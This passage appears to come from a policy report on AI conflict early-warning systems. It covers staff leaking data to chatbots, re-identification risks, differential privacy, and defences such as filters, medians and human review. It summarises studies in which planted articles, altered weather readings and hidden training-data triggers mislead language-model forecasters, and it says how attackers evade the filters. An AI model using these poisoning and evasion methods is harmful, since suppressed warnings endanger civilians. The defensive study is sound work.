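Staff sometimes use public AI tools without asking anyone. Nhando cites a survey of 2,539 aid workers in 144 countries, of whom 93% had used AI tools and 69% used commercial ones such as ChatGPT, nearly always by their own choice. Only 22% worked for an organisation with a formal AI policy. Palmer (2026), in *Sensitive Enterprise Data Uploads to AI Models Double in a Year*, reports a 93% rise in attempts by company employees to upload sensitive data. That figure counts attempts, not leaks, and probably reflects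 wider use of the tools as well as carelessness.

Between 12 and 15 March 2025, a temporary worker at the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority, an Australian disaster agency, uploaded a spreadsheet of more than 12,000 rows to ChatGPT. It held records from a housing programme in the state's flood-prone Northern Rivers region, including names, addresses, dates of birth and health information, but no bank details or passport numbers. The agency's *Resilient Homes Program data breach* reports that 2,031 people were affected.

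The NSW Reconstruction Authority found no evidence that anyone outside had seen the data. But the public did not learn of the leak until October, more than six months after the upload, according to GovTech Review's *NSW Reconstruction Authority reveals serious data breach* (2025). The agency has since blocked uploads of personal information to AI tools and limited the data that staff can download by hand. Its public register still describes the exposure as "ongoing", since it cannot simply retrieve a copy from another company's computers.

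Senior officials make the same mistake. In summer 2025 Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting head of the American government's cyber defence agency CISA, uploaded unclassified contracting documents marked "for official use only" to the public version of ChatGPT, according to The Independent's *Trump’s head of cyber security uploaded ‘sensitive’ materials to a public ChatGPT*, which draws on Politico's unnamed sources. The department blocked the tool for most employees, but Gottumukkala had special permission to use it. An agency spokeswoman called the use "short-term and limited". Automated alerts detected the uploads, but nobody has published the findings of the review that followed.

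Older kinds of software have caused much worse harm. In February 2022 an employee of Britain's Ministry of Defence sent a trusted organisation a file about Afghans who had applied to move to Britain after working with its forces. The file appeared to cover about 150 people but held the details of more than 18,500, according to Khaama Press' *Personal Data of Afghan Allies to Britain Leaked for 50th Time* (2026). The ministry learned of the leak in August 2023, when part of the data appeared in a Facebook group. A court order then kept it secret until July 2025, so most of those at risk had no warning for more than three years.

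Researchers later surveyed 350 Afghans, of whom the ministry had notified 231 that the leak included their data. Forty-nine reported that the leak had led to the killing of a relative or colleague, and 105 reported Taliban raids on their own or their relatives' homes. Tech Times' *UK MoD Afghan Data Breach* (2026) calls the deaths confirmed, but the survey recorded what respondents believed, and the Taliban may have found some victims by other means. The article also reports threats against 200 respondents, or 87%, but that percentage fits only the 231 notified people; 200 is 57% of all 350. The ministry estimates that up to 27,278 people affected by the leak could resettle in Britain, according to the country's Public Accounts Committee.

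The leak did not involve AI, but an early-warning system can leak data the same way when it exports a table with hidden or filtered rows. Counting the people in the file before sending it would have shown that it held 18,500, not 150. In August 2026 Khaama Press reported a 50th data breach in five years involving Afghan applicants, at the International Organization for Migration, which also forecasts displacement. The British government described this breach as limited and low-risk.

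Data on people seeking aid is also valuable to armies. *UN food agency investigates breach exposing data of Gaza aid recipients* (Antoniuk) reports that on 14 May 2026 intruders took the names, identity numbers, phone numbers and neighbourhoods of about 600,000 households in Gaza from a World Food Programme registration app. At three people a household, that would be 1.8 million people, nearly the whole population. taz's *Linke fordert Aufklärung* (2026) reports that the agency took more than two weeks to tell them, and that by September nobody knew who had taken the data. Experts fear that armed forces or intelligence services could use it to find people and mark them as targets. The families had to register to get food, so they could hardly have refused.

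### Datasets that identify people together

Removing names from records does not always hide people's identities. Suppose a camp holds 4,000 displaced people and an agency publishes a record for each, listing only their sex and one of eight age bands. On average, 250 people share each of the 16 possible combinations. If another file adds each person's home district (one of 50) and month of arrival (one of 12), there are 9,600 combinations for 4,000 people. If each person were equally likely to have any combination, about two-thirds would have one that nobody else shared (e^(−4,000/9,600) ≈ 0.66).

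Families arrive together and whole villages flee at once, so the real share would be lower. But someone from the same village may know a person's age, sex and date of flight, and could use these to find the matching record and read the rest of it, such as an illness or the name of a relative abroad.

Location data is even harder to make anonymous. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues examined the phone records of 1.5 million people and found that four points, each an approximate place and hour, were enough to single out 95% of them. Such data could help a warning system detect when people start to flee.

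Combined data from many people can also reveal secrets. In November 2017 the fitness company Strava published a world map of its users' running routes. In January 2018 observers noticed that it showed the outlines of military bases in Syria and Afghanistan, where soldiers were almost the only people using the app. Similarly, a map of how often a warning system's analysts search for each district could reveal which districts interest them.

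### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy is a way of adding random noise so that an output reveals little about any single record. It is a mathematical guarantee about two datasets that are identical except that one includes a certain record. For any output,

probability with the record ≤ *e*^*ε* × probability without it,

and the same holds with the two swapped. The number *ε* (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and a smaller value protects more. With *ε* = 1, including the schoolteacher's report can make any output at most 2.72 times as likely. An attacker who starts with a 50% belief that the report is there has odds of 1 to 1. The output can raise these to at most 2.72 to 1, which is 2.72/3.72, or 73%. An attacker who starts at 10% can reach at most 23%.

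Unlike the protection from removing names, the guarantee holds whatever else the attacker knows, but it weakens with each release. Twelve monthly tables that all include the teacher's report, each with *ε* = 1, have a combined *ε* of 12. Since *e*^12 is about 163,000, the guarantee is then almost meaningless. If each table covers only that month's new reports, each report appears only once, but a teacher who writes every month still appears in all twelve.

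The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in joint guidance with American, British and New Zealand agencies, warns of a trade-off between protection from membership inference and performance on the task. The trade-off is worst for rare events. In the country with 200 districts, suppose villagers send 4 reports of armed men from each of the 4 districts that will turn violent next month, and none from the other 196. The system issues an alert for any district with 3 or more reports, so without noise it would make no errors. A common method adds noise with a typical size of 1.4/*ε* to each district's count.

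| *ε* | Highest belief for an attacker who starts at 50% | False alarms a month | Violent districts caught, of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 100% | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 73% | 5 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 22 | 2.8 |
| 0.1 | 52% | 73 | 2.2 |

With *ε* = 0.1, only 3% of alerts are true, well below the 10% at which acting on them is worthwhile. If the counts were in the hundreds, with 400 reports from each violent district and a threshold of 300, the same noise would almost never change an alert. These figures come from the formula, not from a working system, but the reason for them applies generally. Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the output, and a rare event may have left only one or two records. A forecaster most needs to learn from a case such as a sudden war in a peaceful country, but the privacy guarantee prevents the model from relying heavily on it.

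The method therefore works better for published tables on large populations, such as displacement by region, than for alerts about a single district. It does little for document search, where the user needs to read the report itself.

### Whether to publish the forecast

Several conflict forecasts besides CAST's are already public. Conflict Forecast's *The Project* describes a model based on millions of newspaper articles, whose makers publish its forecasts to help prevent conflict. In 2015 the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum and Dartmouth College launched a public warning system for mass atrocities so that governments and civil society groups could act on its warnings. An aid group without its own analysts can use these forecasts, and anyone can later check whether they were right.

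Checking is important because warning systems are hard to judge from outside. *A review and comparison of conflict early warning systems* (Rød, Gåsste and Hegre, 2024) found that developers needed to make their data and code easier to access, and that the systems' basic settings differed considerably. United Nations University argues that governments hoard intelligence for competitive advantage, and that international bodies could help them share data and connect their warning systems.

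A public forecast can change what it predicts. *Predictive peacebuilding*, published by GESDA, a Geneva foundation that studies emerging science, gives the example of a forecast of war that makes people flee, which raises tensions and helps start the war. Good Authority warns that precautions can have the same effect if the other side mistakes them for preparations to attack. These are plausible arguments rather than measured effects, and a warning can also prevent violence by bringing in mediators.

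Successful relief work can make accurate forecasts look wrong. Suppose a ministry publishes a forecast of 0.30 for each of 100 provinces and its relief work halves the risk. Fighting breaks out in about 15 provinces instead of 30, and outsiders conclude that the forecasts were twice as high as they should have been. They could correct for this only if the ministry also published what it had done in each province.

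Publishing forecasts also gives an adversary feedback. GESDA's *Predicting the onset of armed conflict* notes that public predictions can reveal the thresholds at which intervention becomes likely. A state planning an offensive could watch its neighbour's weekly forecast, see that diplomats went to the border when it reached 0.12 but not when it was 0.08, and adjust its concealment to keep the forecast below 0.10. It could also see whether the articles it planted were affecting the forecast.

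How much a forecast reveals depends on the data behind it. If a model uses only public data and public code, an adversary can run it and gains little from the published result. A forecast that also uses secret intelligence can reveal that the intelligence exists. Suppose the public model gives the border province 0.10 and the ministry publishes 0.30. The published odds are almost four times as high (0.43 against 0.11), so the militias know that the ministry has a source they have not found, and may start looking for the teacher. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise agencies to classify an AI system's output at the same level as its input, which would stop the ministry from publishing that forecast.

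Withholding a warning can also do harm, usually to people outside the government. The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Afghan allies left in danger by years of delay* accepts that a short period of secrecy about the Afghan leak may have been justified, but concludes that the court order lasted far too long and damaged public trust. The secrecy kept the Taliban from learning how much the file contained, but it also left applicants unaware that they should move house.

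Forecasters may also be held responsible for not giving a warning. After an earthquake killed about 300 people in the Italian town of L'Aquila in 2009, a court convicted a group of scientists of manslaughter for failing to warn residents. An appeal court later cleared them. Rostami-Tabar (2024) uses the case to show how poorly probabilities fit ordinary ideas of blame. A ministry that forecast a 15% chance of fighting and kept it secret could face similar anger if fighting broke out.

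Publishing late avoids some of these problems. If the ministry released each forecast after the month it covered, outsiders could score it, and the commanders could not use it to plan that month's attack. But the commanders could still study old forecasts to learn which of their preparations the system had detected, and the families along the road would get no warning.

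## Technical defences against false data

Before a false truce report can lower a forecast, somebody must publish it, a search must find it, a model must read it, and software must combine the model's answers into one probability. Engineers have proposed a check at each step, and researchers have tested some of them against planted articles and altered weather readings. The checks that worked best against planted articles also discarded true reports, which is a serious problem in a place with few reporters.

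### Signatures and records of changes

In May 2025 the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, including the American National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, advised organisations to track the provenance of all the data their AI systems use. Provenance is a checkable record of where data came from and who has changed it.

The supplier of a dataset computes a hash, a short code computed from the file, and signs it with a secret key. The ministry uses the supplier's public key to check that the signature is genuine and that the hash matches the file it received. The signature is needed because an intruder who replaced the file could also replace the hash, but could not produce a valid signature without the secret key.

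The agencies also recommend a log that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones, with each revision signed by the person who made it. This would protect the ministry's file of 300 past crises, where altering two records was enough to remove the alert for the border province. The altered records would fail the signature check, and the agencies advise operators to abort the training run and audit the whole database when that happens. An intruder who stole an employee's key could still sign a false revision, but the log would keep the original record and show whose key was used.

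Late reports change the totals even without tampering, which makes tampering hard to spot. If ACLED signed each revision, the ministry could at least confirm that the new records came from ACLED.

A signature proves who issued a record but doesn't prove that the record is true. If an ACLED researcher believed a false report, ACLED would sign a record of a battle that never happened. A satellite operator that falsified its readings would sign those too. The guidance gives the same warning about content credentials, which are signed notes attached to a photograph or article that describe its origin and edits.

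Signing data takes little computing power, but it requires staff to manage the keys. A ministry that rejected all unsigned data might therefore lose the small charities and local networks that report from places nobody else covers.

Ordinary web pages are harder to protect. Some training datasets are only lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy a lapsed address and put new content there. If the list includes a hash of each page, the developer can discard any page that has changed, although this also removes pages whose owners corrected a mistake. Most crawled pages have no trusted original to compare them with. The agencies advise organisations that cannot check such data themselves not to use it until better safeguards exist. A ministry that buys a large language model can hardly follow this advice, because developers train nearly all such models on crawled pages.

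### Lists of approved publishers

Lu and Zhang tested a rule that let their forecaster read only the 2,000 most frequent publishers in its archive, out of about 10,600. The rule cancelled the effect of planted articles that carried the names of obscure websites. Five such articles raised the average forecast by 0.215 without the rule and changed it by −0.004 with it. The forecaster's accuracy on the unaltered archive barely changed, with a Brier score of 0.248 with the rule and 0.250 without it.

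The researchers then put the names of approved publishers on the same articles. The attack was as strong as before: the average forecast rose by 0.213, and 77% of the forecasts that had been below 50% rose above it. The publisher's name in a crawled archive is only a label that came with the text, so software outside the model has to establish who published an article before the model reads it, for example by checking the web address that served it or the signature on the publisher's feed.

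Even a verified publisher can carry false news. Zhang and Stadie point out that an approved list would probably include paid press-release services, through which anyone can publish, though they did not test such a list. Intruders can also take over a genuine account. *Preventing Poisoning Attacks on AI based Threat Intelligence Systems* (Khurana, Mittal and Joshi, 2018) describes a false report on the Associated Press's Twitter account that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones index of American shares then fell 145 points in two minutes.

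A list based on size would also exclude many of the outlets an early-warning system needs. Such a list did not hurt Lu and Zhang's forecaster, because their questions came from prediction platforms, where most topics attract wide coverage. The first report of fighting over the road in the border province is more likely to come from a local paper than from one of the world's 2,000 busiest publishers. The ministry could add that paper by hand, but attackers would then have a reason to break into its website.

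Khurana and colleagues tried scoring each source instead of accepting or rejecting it. Their program rated the credibility of Reddit posts about computer security, using the text, the links and the account's history. It classified 72% of posts correctly on a test set with about equal numbers of credible and doubtful posts. Older posts tended to score as more credible, which would be a drawback in a system that needs to react to recent news.

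### Filters that examine the text

A filter for machine-written text looks for wording that a language model can predict unusually easily, usually measured by perplexity. A perplexity of 3 means that predicting each word is, on average, as uncertain as choosing between three equally likely words. In Lu and Zhang's experiment, the typical planted article scored 2.9 and the typical genuine one 8.9. A cut-off that discarded 5% of genuine news removed every planted article, or 92% of them when a different model calculated the perplexity.

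This protection largely disappeared when the researchers had the articles written in more varied language. The filter then caught only 31% of them, and the rest still moved 67% of forecasts across 50%, compared with 74% without any filter. Stronger models may evade such filters without being told to vary their language. Zhang and Stadie ran a detector on 230 articles that a stronger model had drafted for their prediction-market questions, and 226 scored within the normal range for genuine news. Such filters also look for signs of machine writing rather than falsehood, so they can miss false reports written by people and block genuine news written with a language model.

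Zhang and Stadie instead had the forecasting model discard any retrieved passage it classified as fabricated before making a forecast. Microsoft and Nvidia sell similar screening tools, but those look for hidden instructions, sensitive data or irrelevant text, not false news.

The judge removed 99.7% of the fabricated articles on share-price questions. Among forecasts that had opposed a fabricated article, 74% switched to the article's side without the judge and 23% with it, about the same share as when the model never saw the article. But the judge also removed 34% of the genuine passages and 47% of the genuine new articles that the researchers added as a control.

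Those losses would matter most where news is scarce. Suppose the judge discards 47% of true reports that the militias are massing, deciding on each report independently.

| Independent true reports | Chance that the filter discards all of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 47% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 10% |

Reports of a crisis in a capital city would pass this filter, but in a district with a single reporter, the ministry would lose nearly half of its first warnings. That estimate uses a 47% rate from financial news, and the rate for conflict reports could be higher or lower.

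The filter also made forecasts smaller. Of those that had been large enough to act on, only 37% remained that large and kept the same direction. On days without an attack, the filter changed 27% of decisions, but rerunning the unfiltered system changed 18%, so the filter itself accounts for about 9 percentage points. The tests showed no clear loss of accuracy, though the sample was too small to reveal a difference of a few points.

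An attacker can often get past the judge by changing one fact in a genuine article. The judge removed only 35% of such articles, and 32% of opposing forecasts switched whether or not the filter was on. A wholly invented story switched 74%, so the filter still weakens the attacker's best option.

### Separate forecasts and their median

A system can also limit how much any one article can change the forecast by making several forecasts from different articles and reporting the median, the middle value when they are in order. Suppose seven forecasts for a border province run from 0.12 to 0.18 in steps of 0.01, and planted articles pull some of them down to 0.02, starting with the highest. The median falls from 0.15 to 0.12 if three forecasts are pulled down, and to 0.02 if four are.

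| Corrupted forecasts, of 7 | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.150 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.127 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.106 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.086 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.067 | 0.02 |

With three of the seven forecasts corrupted, the average is below the alert threshold of 0.10, but the median is still above it. Three corrupted forecasts can never push the median outside the range of the honest ones, whatever values they take. An attacker who corrupts four has a majority and can set the median. Three can still suppress an alert if even one honest forecast is below the threshold. If the lowest honest forecast had been 0.08, for example, three corrupted ones could have brought the median down to 0.08.

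The method works only if the forecasts don't share articles, since otherwise one planted report can corrupt them all. Lu and Zhang therefore made one forecast from each article, plus one without any article, for about seven forecasts per question.

| | No defence | Median of separate forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| One planted article: average rise | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| One planted article: forecasts that crossed 50% | 56% | 18% |
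| Five planted articles: average rise | 0.215 | 0.132 |
| Five planted articles: forecasts that crossed 50% | 74% | 52% |

Against one planted article, the defence reduced the effect almost to the 12% or 13% of forecasts that cross by chance. Against five, it failed about half the time, because the planted articles were then usually the majority. Unusually for a defence, it also improved accuracy on the unaltered archive, lowering the Brier score from 0.250 to 0.222. It did so because reading articles one at a time removed the forecaster's bias towards yes, so a system without that bias would gain less.

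Zhang and Stadie divided their archive into eight parts and made one forecast from each. A single planted article could then reach only one forecast, and it reversed 14% of opposing forecasts, compared with 82% when it reached all eight. When the attacker instead published four articles covering the same invented event from different angles, the articles spread across the parts and reversed 38%. Against this attack, the defence did no better than eight forecasts that shared one archive.

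The main drawback of dividing the archive for early warning is that it also weakens true news. Suppose one local reporter writes that the militias are massing, and only one of the eight forecasts includes the story. That forecast is 0.45 and the other seven are 0.06. The average, 0.109, would trigger an alert, but the median, 0.06, would not. A lone true report has the same effect on the median as a lone false one. In the experiment, the divided system responded about a third less to genuine new articles. Differential privacy has a similar drawback, because it also limits the influence of any single record.

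### The two defences together

The judge misses genuine articles in which one fact has been altered, and the median fails when invented stories reach enough of the forecasts, so Zhang and Stadie combined the two by running the judge separately in each of the eight parts. They measured how many of the share-price forecasts that had opposed the attacker switched sides. When they reran the undefended system without any planted article, 9% of these forecasts switched.

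| Planted in the archive | Divided archive only | Divided archive and filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 invented article | 15% | 11% |
| 4 invented articles, different angles | 38% | 11% |
| 4 genuine articles, one fact changed | 17% | 7% |
| 16 genuine articles, one fact changed | 26% | 18% |

The combination withstood four articles of either kind. With sixteen altered copies of a genuine article, at least one copy got past the filter in 38% of the forecasts used to calculate the medians, which met the standard for failure the researchers had set before the test. They had only 42 questions at that scale, so the true rate is uncertain. They did not test more than sixteen copies, though a state could easily publish that many.

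On days without an attack, the combined defence changed 29% of decisions and discarded 39% of the genuine passages it retrieved. The share of forecasts too small to act on rose from 62% to 76%. Each question needed 48 calls to the model, 40 for filtering and eight for forecasting, while the simplest forecaster needed one.

A ministry can use this defence only if it controls the search index, because nobody can divide the open web into eight separate parts. The commercial designs that most often found planted articles search the open web, so they could use only the filter. A ministry might search its own downloaded copy of the news to keep its questions private, and it could then use both defences.

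### Detecting altered weather readings

Weather services' quality checks catch broken instruments, but the attack on GenCast used changes small enough to pass as ordinary error. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* examines whether a better statistical test could detect these changes.

The defender had an unrealistic advantage because it knew the exact size of the usual error in the merged grid, and that size never changed. An attack raises the variance of the error from *σ*² to *σ*² + *ε*², where *σ* is the usual error and *ε* is the attacker's addition. The defender's test looks for this increase. It detected 3.07% of the attacks on wind forecasts, 2.96% of those on temperature and 0.20% of those on rain. Two older attack methods needed much larger changes, and the test detected more than 95% of those attacks in most cases.

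The increase is hard to detect because the measured error also varies by chance. One weather variable has 65,160 values on the grid. Even if the errors were independent, the measured spread of that many values would vary by about 0.28% from one grid to the next (1/√(2 × 65,160)), more than three times the 0.08% that the attack typically added. A real weather service does not know its usual error exactly, so it would find the attack even harder to detect and would also raise false alarms.

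The researchers considered several alternatives and found a weakness in each:

- **Checking extreme forecasts against a physics-based model.** This could expose an invented storm. It would miss a hidden one, because a calm forecast would not prompt a check. AI models also sometimes predict real extremes earlier, so a disagreement does not prove an attack.
- **Training the model on attacked examples.** This has made models more robust in other fields, but for a global weather model it would probably cost too much or reduce accuracy.
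- **Using only trusted sources.** This might make forecasts less accurate, and an adversary could still break into a trusted source.

A service could fix the main fault of the first option by comparing the two forecasts every day, not only when the AI model predicts something extreme. ECMWF already runs both kinds of model. Signatures on satellite data would stop outsiders from altering readings in transit, but would not stop an operator from falsifying its own. The researchers wanted services to delay wide use of AI weather models until they could fully trust their data, but ECMWF had already put one into operation.

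### Cleaning training data

Developers already filter the web pages they train on, but ordinary filters remove low-quality text rather than false claims. Graf and colleagues found that 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of similar pages with their original comments, a difference they did not consider significant. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose. In the researchers' test, rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but kept about two-thirds of the false claims. Rewriting would therefore do more against some hidden triggers than against a political bias.

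One study suggests treating comments differently from the articles above them. A developer could delete all comments, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, or flag text that appeared between two crawls of the same page. Nobody has measured the effects of these options, and deleting comments would also remove much ordinary discussion. Website owners could also block anonymous posts. The publishing software WordPress runs 85% of the pages with comments that the study found, so a change to its default settings could block anonymous posts on many of them.

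The joint guidance recommends software that finds and removes unusual examples before training. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three such detectors, and a language model as a judge, against an attacker who contributed examples to a model's later training. Most of the set-ups found none of the planted examples. The examples stayed on topic and contained nothing harmful, so they did not look unusual.

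The guidance also recommends adding clean data until it outnumbers the false data. This works well for the ministry's small statistical model, because two altered records matter far less among 2,000 similar crises than among 20. But it works badly against hidden triggers in large language models, where the number of corrupted documents matters more than their share. Souly and colleagues think that continued training on clean data may eventually remove a trigger in some settings, but the triggers in later experiments by Hu and colleagues survived it.

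For crawled data, the agencies suggest trusting a claim only if it appears on many websites. This stops an attacker with one site, but not the Pravda network, whose many sites republish the same material. To stop the network as well, developers would first have to group copies and count each group once. A ministry that buys a finished model can ask the supplier to certify that the model's training data contained no known compromised data. Certification is useful, but it doesn't protect against corruption that nobody has discovered.

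### Independent forecasts and conflicting sources

A planted article that fools one forecasting system may not affect another. Lu and Zhang suggest comparing forecasts with prediction markets, whose prices had a Brier score of 0.074 on their questions, far better than any of their forecasters. One question asked whether Tether, a company that issues a digital currency, would become insolvent in 2025. The market price implied a 9% chance, and the forecaster's estimate was 15%. Five planted articles raised the forecaster's estimate to 95%, far enough from the market price for any automatic comparison to flag.

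Few such markets exist for fighting in a remote province, and traders can be misled by the same false news. Prices can then seem to confirm a false report for a while, as Litecoin's did after the false report about Walmart.

A foreign ministry would do better to compare its language-model forecaster with a conflict model that learns from event data. A false truce report usually adds no battle or attack to that data, so the conflict model's forecast for the border province would stay at 0.15 while the language-model forecaster's fell to 0.05.

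The ministry would have to decide how large a gap to investigate. Suppose the two systems normally differ by about 0.05, in either direction, and the ministry investigates any gap above 0.10. In a country with 200 districts, about nine would exceed this by chance each month, which is manageable on top of the 23 alerts that analysts already receive. But a state that knew the rule could lower the forecast from 0.15 to 0.09, which would remove the alert and leave a gap of only 0.06.

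Lu and Zhang also propose that a system should report more uncertainty when its sources disagree. Zhang and Stadie found that models do not do this by themselves when given two contradictory articles, so the software would have to do it. If the forecasts that include the truce report are near 0.04 and the others near 0.20, the system could give a range of 0.04 to 0.20 instead of a single figure, and send an alert whenever the top of the range exceeds 0.10.

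This rule would prevent the missed warning, but an adversary could exploit it by planting alarming stories about peaceful districts. Twenty such stories a month could make acting on every alert cost more than it saves. It would be cheaper to send conflicting sources to an analyst, who could telephone the province before anyone moved supplies.

Zhang and Stadie suggest, but have not tested, a related rule that gives less weight to any event with only one source. It would use doubts about single sources that the AIA Forecaster's supervising agent already records in some of its explanations. In a district with one reporter, the rule would also give less weight to every true report.

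The joint guidance suggests comparing a system's current data with its past data to tell an attack from ordinary change, treating sudden, large changes as signs of an attack and slow ones as signs that the world has changed. Early-warning data often shows the opposite pattern. ACLED can add many genuine late records at once, whereas a neighbour can gradually raise a satellite program's alert threshold by holding monthly exercises.

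### Tests on early-warning tasks

Nobody appears to have tested any of these defences on forecasts of war or unrest at a government's own alert threshold.

| Defence | What researchers tested it on |
|---|---|
| Publisher list, machine-text filter, median of separate forecasts | 500 prediction-platform questions, with small models (Lu and Zhang) |
| Judge filter, divided archive, both together | Share prices (Zhang and Stadie) |
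| Statistical detection of altered readings | Simulated false warnings of extreme weather (Imgrund and colleagues) |
| Comparison with markets, wider ranges, discounting single sources | Proposals only |

Only the weather test concerned an early-warning task, and the defence failed in that test. The results for share prices may not carry over to wars, because a large company usually has plenty of genuine news to set against a false story, while a border district may have none.

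A ministry could test defences against false reports without publishing any. It would take a private copy of the news from the weeks before past outbreaks of fighting, add false truce reports, and count the missed warnings at its own alert threshold with and without each defence. It would do the same for peaceful districts to count false alarms. Finding enough outbreaks would be difficult, because new wars are rare and a model's training data may already include the outcome of any that began before its training ended. Ministries would have to pool cases from around the world or test on smaller clashes.

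## People, procedures and rules

A telephone call to the border province can settle whether a truce is real, which no filter or signature can do. This helps only if someone makes the call and the ministry lets the answer overrule the forecast.

### Separate models or one platform

Balakrishnan and colleagues proposed in April 2025 that the British and American intelligence services build their warning systems in three phases. The services would first collect and standardise data on past crises, then run several smaller models from different suppliers, each confined to one kind of data.

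| Who builds the model | Data | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Open sources | Large regions, such as South-East Asia |
| Government | Official-sensitive | Smaller areas and routes |
| Government | Secret | Particular groups |
| Government | Top secret | Particular people |

An analyst with the right clearances would compare the results and weigh them against ordinary intelligence. Each developer would write a system card, a document describing the model's limits and assumptions and the evidence for relying on it. The services would also test models on past crises such as Pearl Harbor or the Arab Spring, using only the information that analysts had beforehand. The tests also need recent crises that came to nothing, because a language model's training data may include how the older crises ended, and tests on disasters alone cannot measure how often a model raises a false alarm.

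In the last phase, a single contractor would merge everything into one platform that simulates thousands of possible futures. The platform might find links that separate models miss, for instance between bread prices in open sources and troop movements in secret ones. But its forecasts would be harder to trace to their causes. With separate models, an analyst can see that the open-source model gives the border province 0.05 and the secret one 0.30, and ask why. A merged platform might show only 0.15. Balakrishnan and colleagues accept that merging complicates traceability, and call smaller, more focused models "architecturally the better choice".

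A breach of the platform would also do more damage. Suppose each system has a 5% chance of being breached each year, and the secrets are split equally among four separate models. The chance of at least one breach is then about 19% a year, against 5% for the platform. The average share of secrets lost is 5% a year either way, but the chance of losing everything in a year falls from one in 20 to one in 160,000 (0.05⁴). This assumes the breaches are independent, which they would not be if the analyst who compares the models could open all four from one computer.

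If the ministry classified each forecast at the level of its most secret input, all the platform's forecasts would be top secret, and the embassy officer who most needed one might lack the clearance to read it.

Separate models protect against error only if they make different mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) points out that research on AI forecasting has concentrated on accuracy and neglected whether models err together. A ministry could use its own records to check whether its models do. If two models each miss a quarter of conflicts and their errors are independent, the second will miss about a quarter of those the first misses. If it misses 80% of them, the ministry is paying for a second model that adds little protection.

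### How often people catch wrong advice

Both designs rely on a person to notice when a model is wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from features such as tail shape. An AI system or a human analyst then gave a recommendation, which was sometimes wrong, and the cadets could change their answer. The study compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people of similar age in nine countries, who had taken the same test in 2022.

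The main analysis used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against a guide. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the cadets followed wrong advice about 8% of the time and the public about 18%. Both groups rejected correct advice far more often, in 44% of all the cadets' results and 45% of the public's. However, the researchers counted every failure to switch as a rejection, so some participants may have trusted their own judgement.

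Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. That is sensible if the description is true, but a supplier that exaggerates its testing would gain undeserved trust.

Experts in other fields make both kinds of mistake:

- In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors who saw only the AI's label gave the wrong answer on 66% of the questions that the AI got wrong, compared with 75.5% for lay people. Participants who saw no AI suggestions did better on those questions.
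- BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* reports that the accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from nearly 80% to 45% when the AI misled them.
- In another experiment, which MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, describes, more than 225 radiologists used an AI tool that was better than about three-quarters of them. Their average accuracy did not improve, because they gave the tool too little weight.

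Both mistakes have killed people in war. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and an American one after the system misidentified them as missiles.

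People need feedback to learn to distrust a bad adviser. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss five reasoning questions with a language model. The researchers told the model to argue for the right or wrong answer and recorded how often it persuaded people on the last question.

| | Model had always been right | Model had always been wrong |
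|---|---|---|
| People learned the correct answer after each question | 67% | 21% |
| People learned nothing | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, people could not tell a good adviser from a bad one. A model told to argue for a falsehood is more persuasive than a bare probability, so the figures may overstate the danger when the advice is a forecast. But a ministry whose region has two new wars a year gets almost no feedback on its war forecasts, and an analyst could leave the job before learning whether the system was any good.

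None of these experiments measured how often people overlook a problem that the system did not flag, which is the failure that would most help an attacker. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls this an error of omission and separates it from an error of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues could measure only commission. An attacker could cause an error of omission by planting an article that keeps a forecast below the alert threshold, and nobody knows how often analysts would notice.

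### Too many alerts and too little time

An analyst with two working days for the month's 23 alerts has about 42 minutes for each. If bad data or an attacker adds 20 more, the time per alert falls to 22 minutes, which may not be enough to reach anyone by phone. Repeated false alarms also lead people to stop using a system, a problem often called alarm fatigue.

In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, warns that analysts may also give too much weight to AI assessments because the assessments sound authoritative.

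Review can still be very valuable, but only if the reviewer rarely dismisses true alerts. In the country with 200 districts, 3 of 23 alerts are true, each response costs 2 million, and responding to a true alert avoids a loss of 20 million. The figures below exclude the reviewer's time.

| Share of alerts that the reviewer dismisses | Balance for the month |
|---|---|
| None (the government acts on everything) | +14 million |
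| Half of the false ones, none of the true ones | +34 million |
| Half of the false ones, a third of the true ones | +16 million |
| Half of the false ones, half of the true ones | +7 million |

A reviewer who randomly dismisses half of the true alerts and half of the false ones leaves the ministry worse off than having no reviewer. Analysts also have a reason to lean towards dismissing alerts. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, so an analyst may fear raising a false alarm more than failing to warn of a war.

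### Making review work

Asking analysts for their own forecast before showing them the model's can keep its answer from shaping theirs. If an analyst writes down 0.14 based on an embassy cable and then sees that the model gives 0.05, the gap is a reason to look for a false report. An analyst who sees 0.05 first may adjust only slightly from it. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study for British intelligence, lists this kind of anchoring among the risks of AI-assisted analysis.

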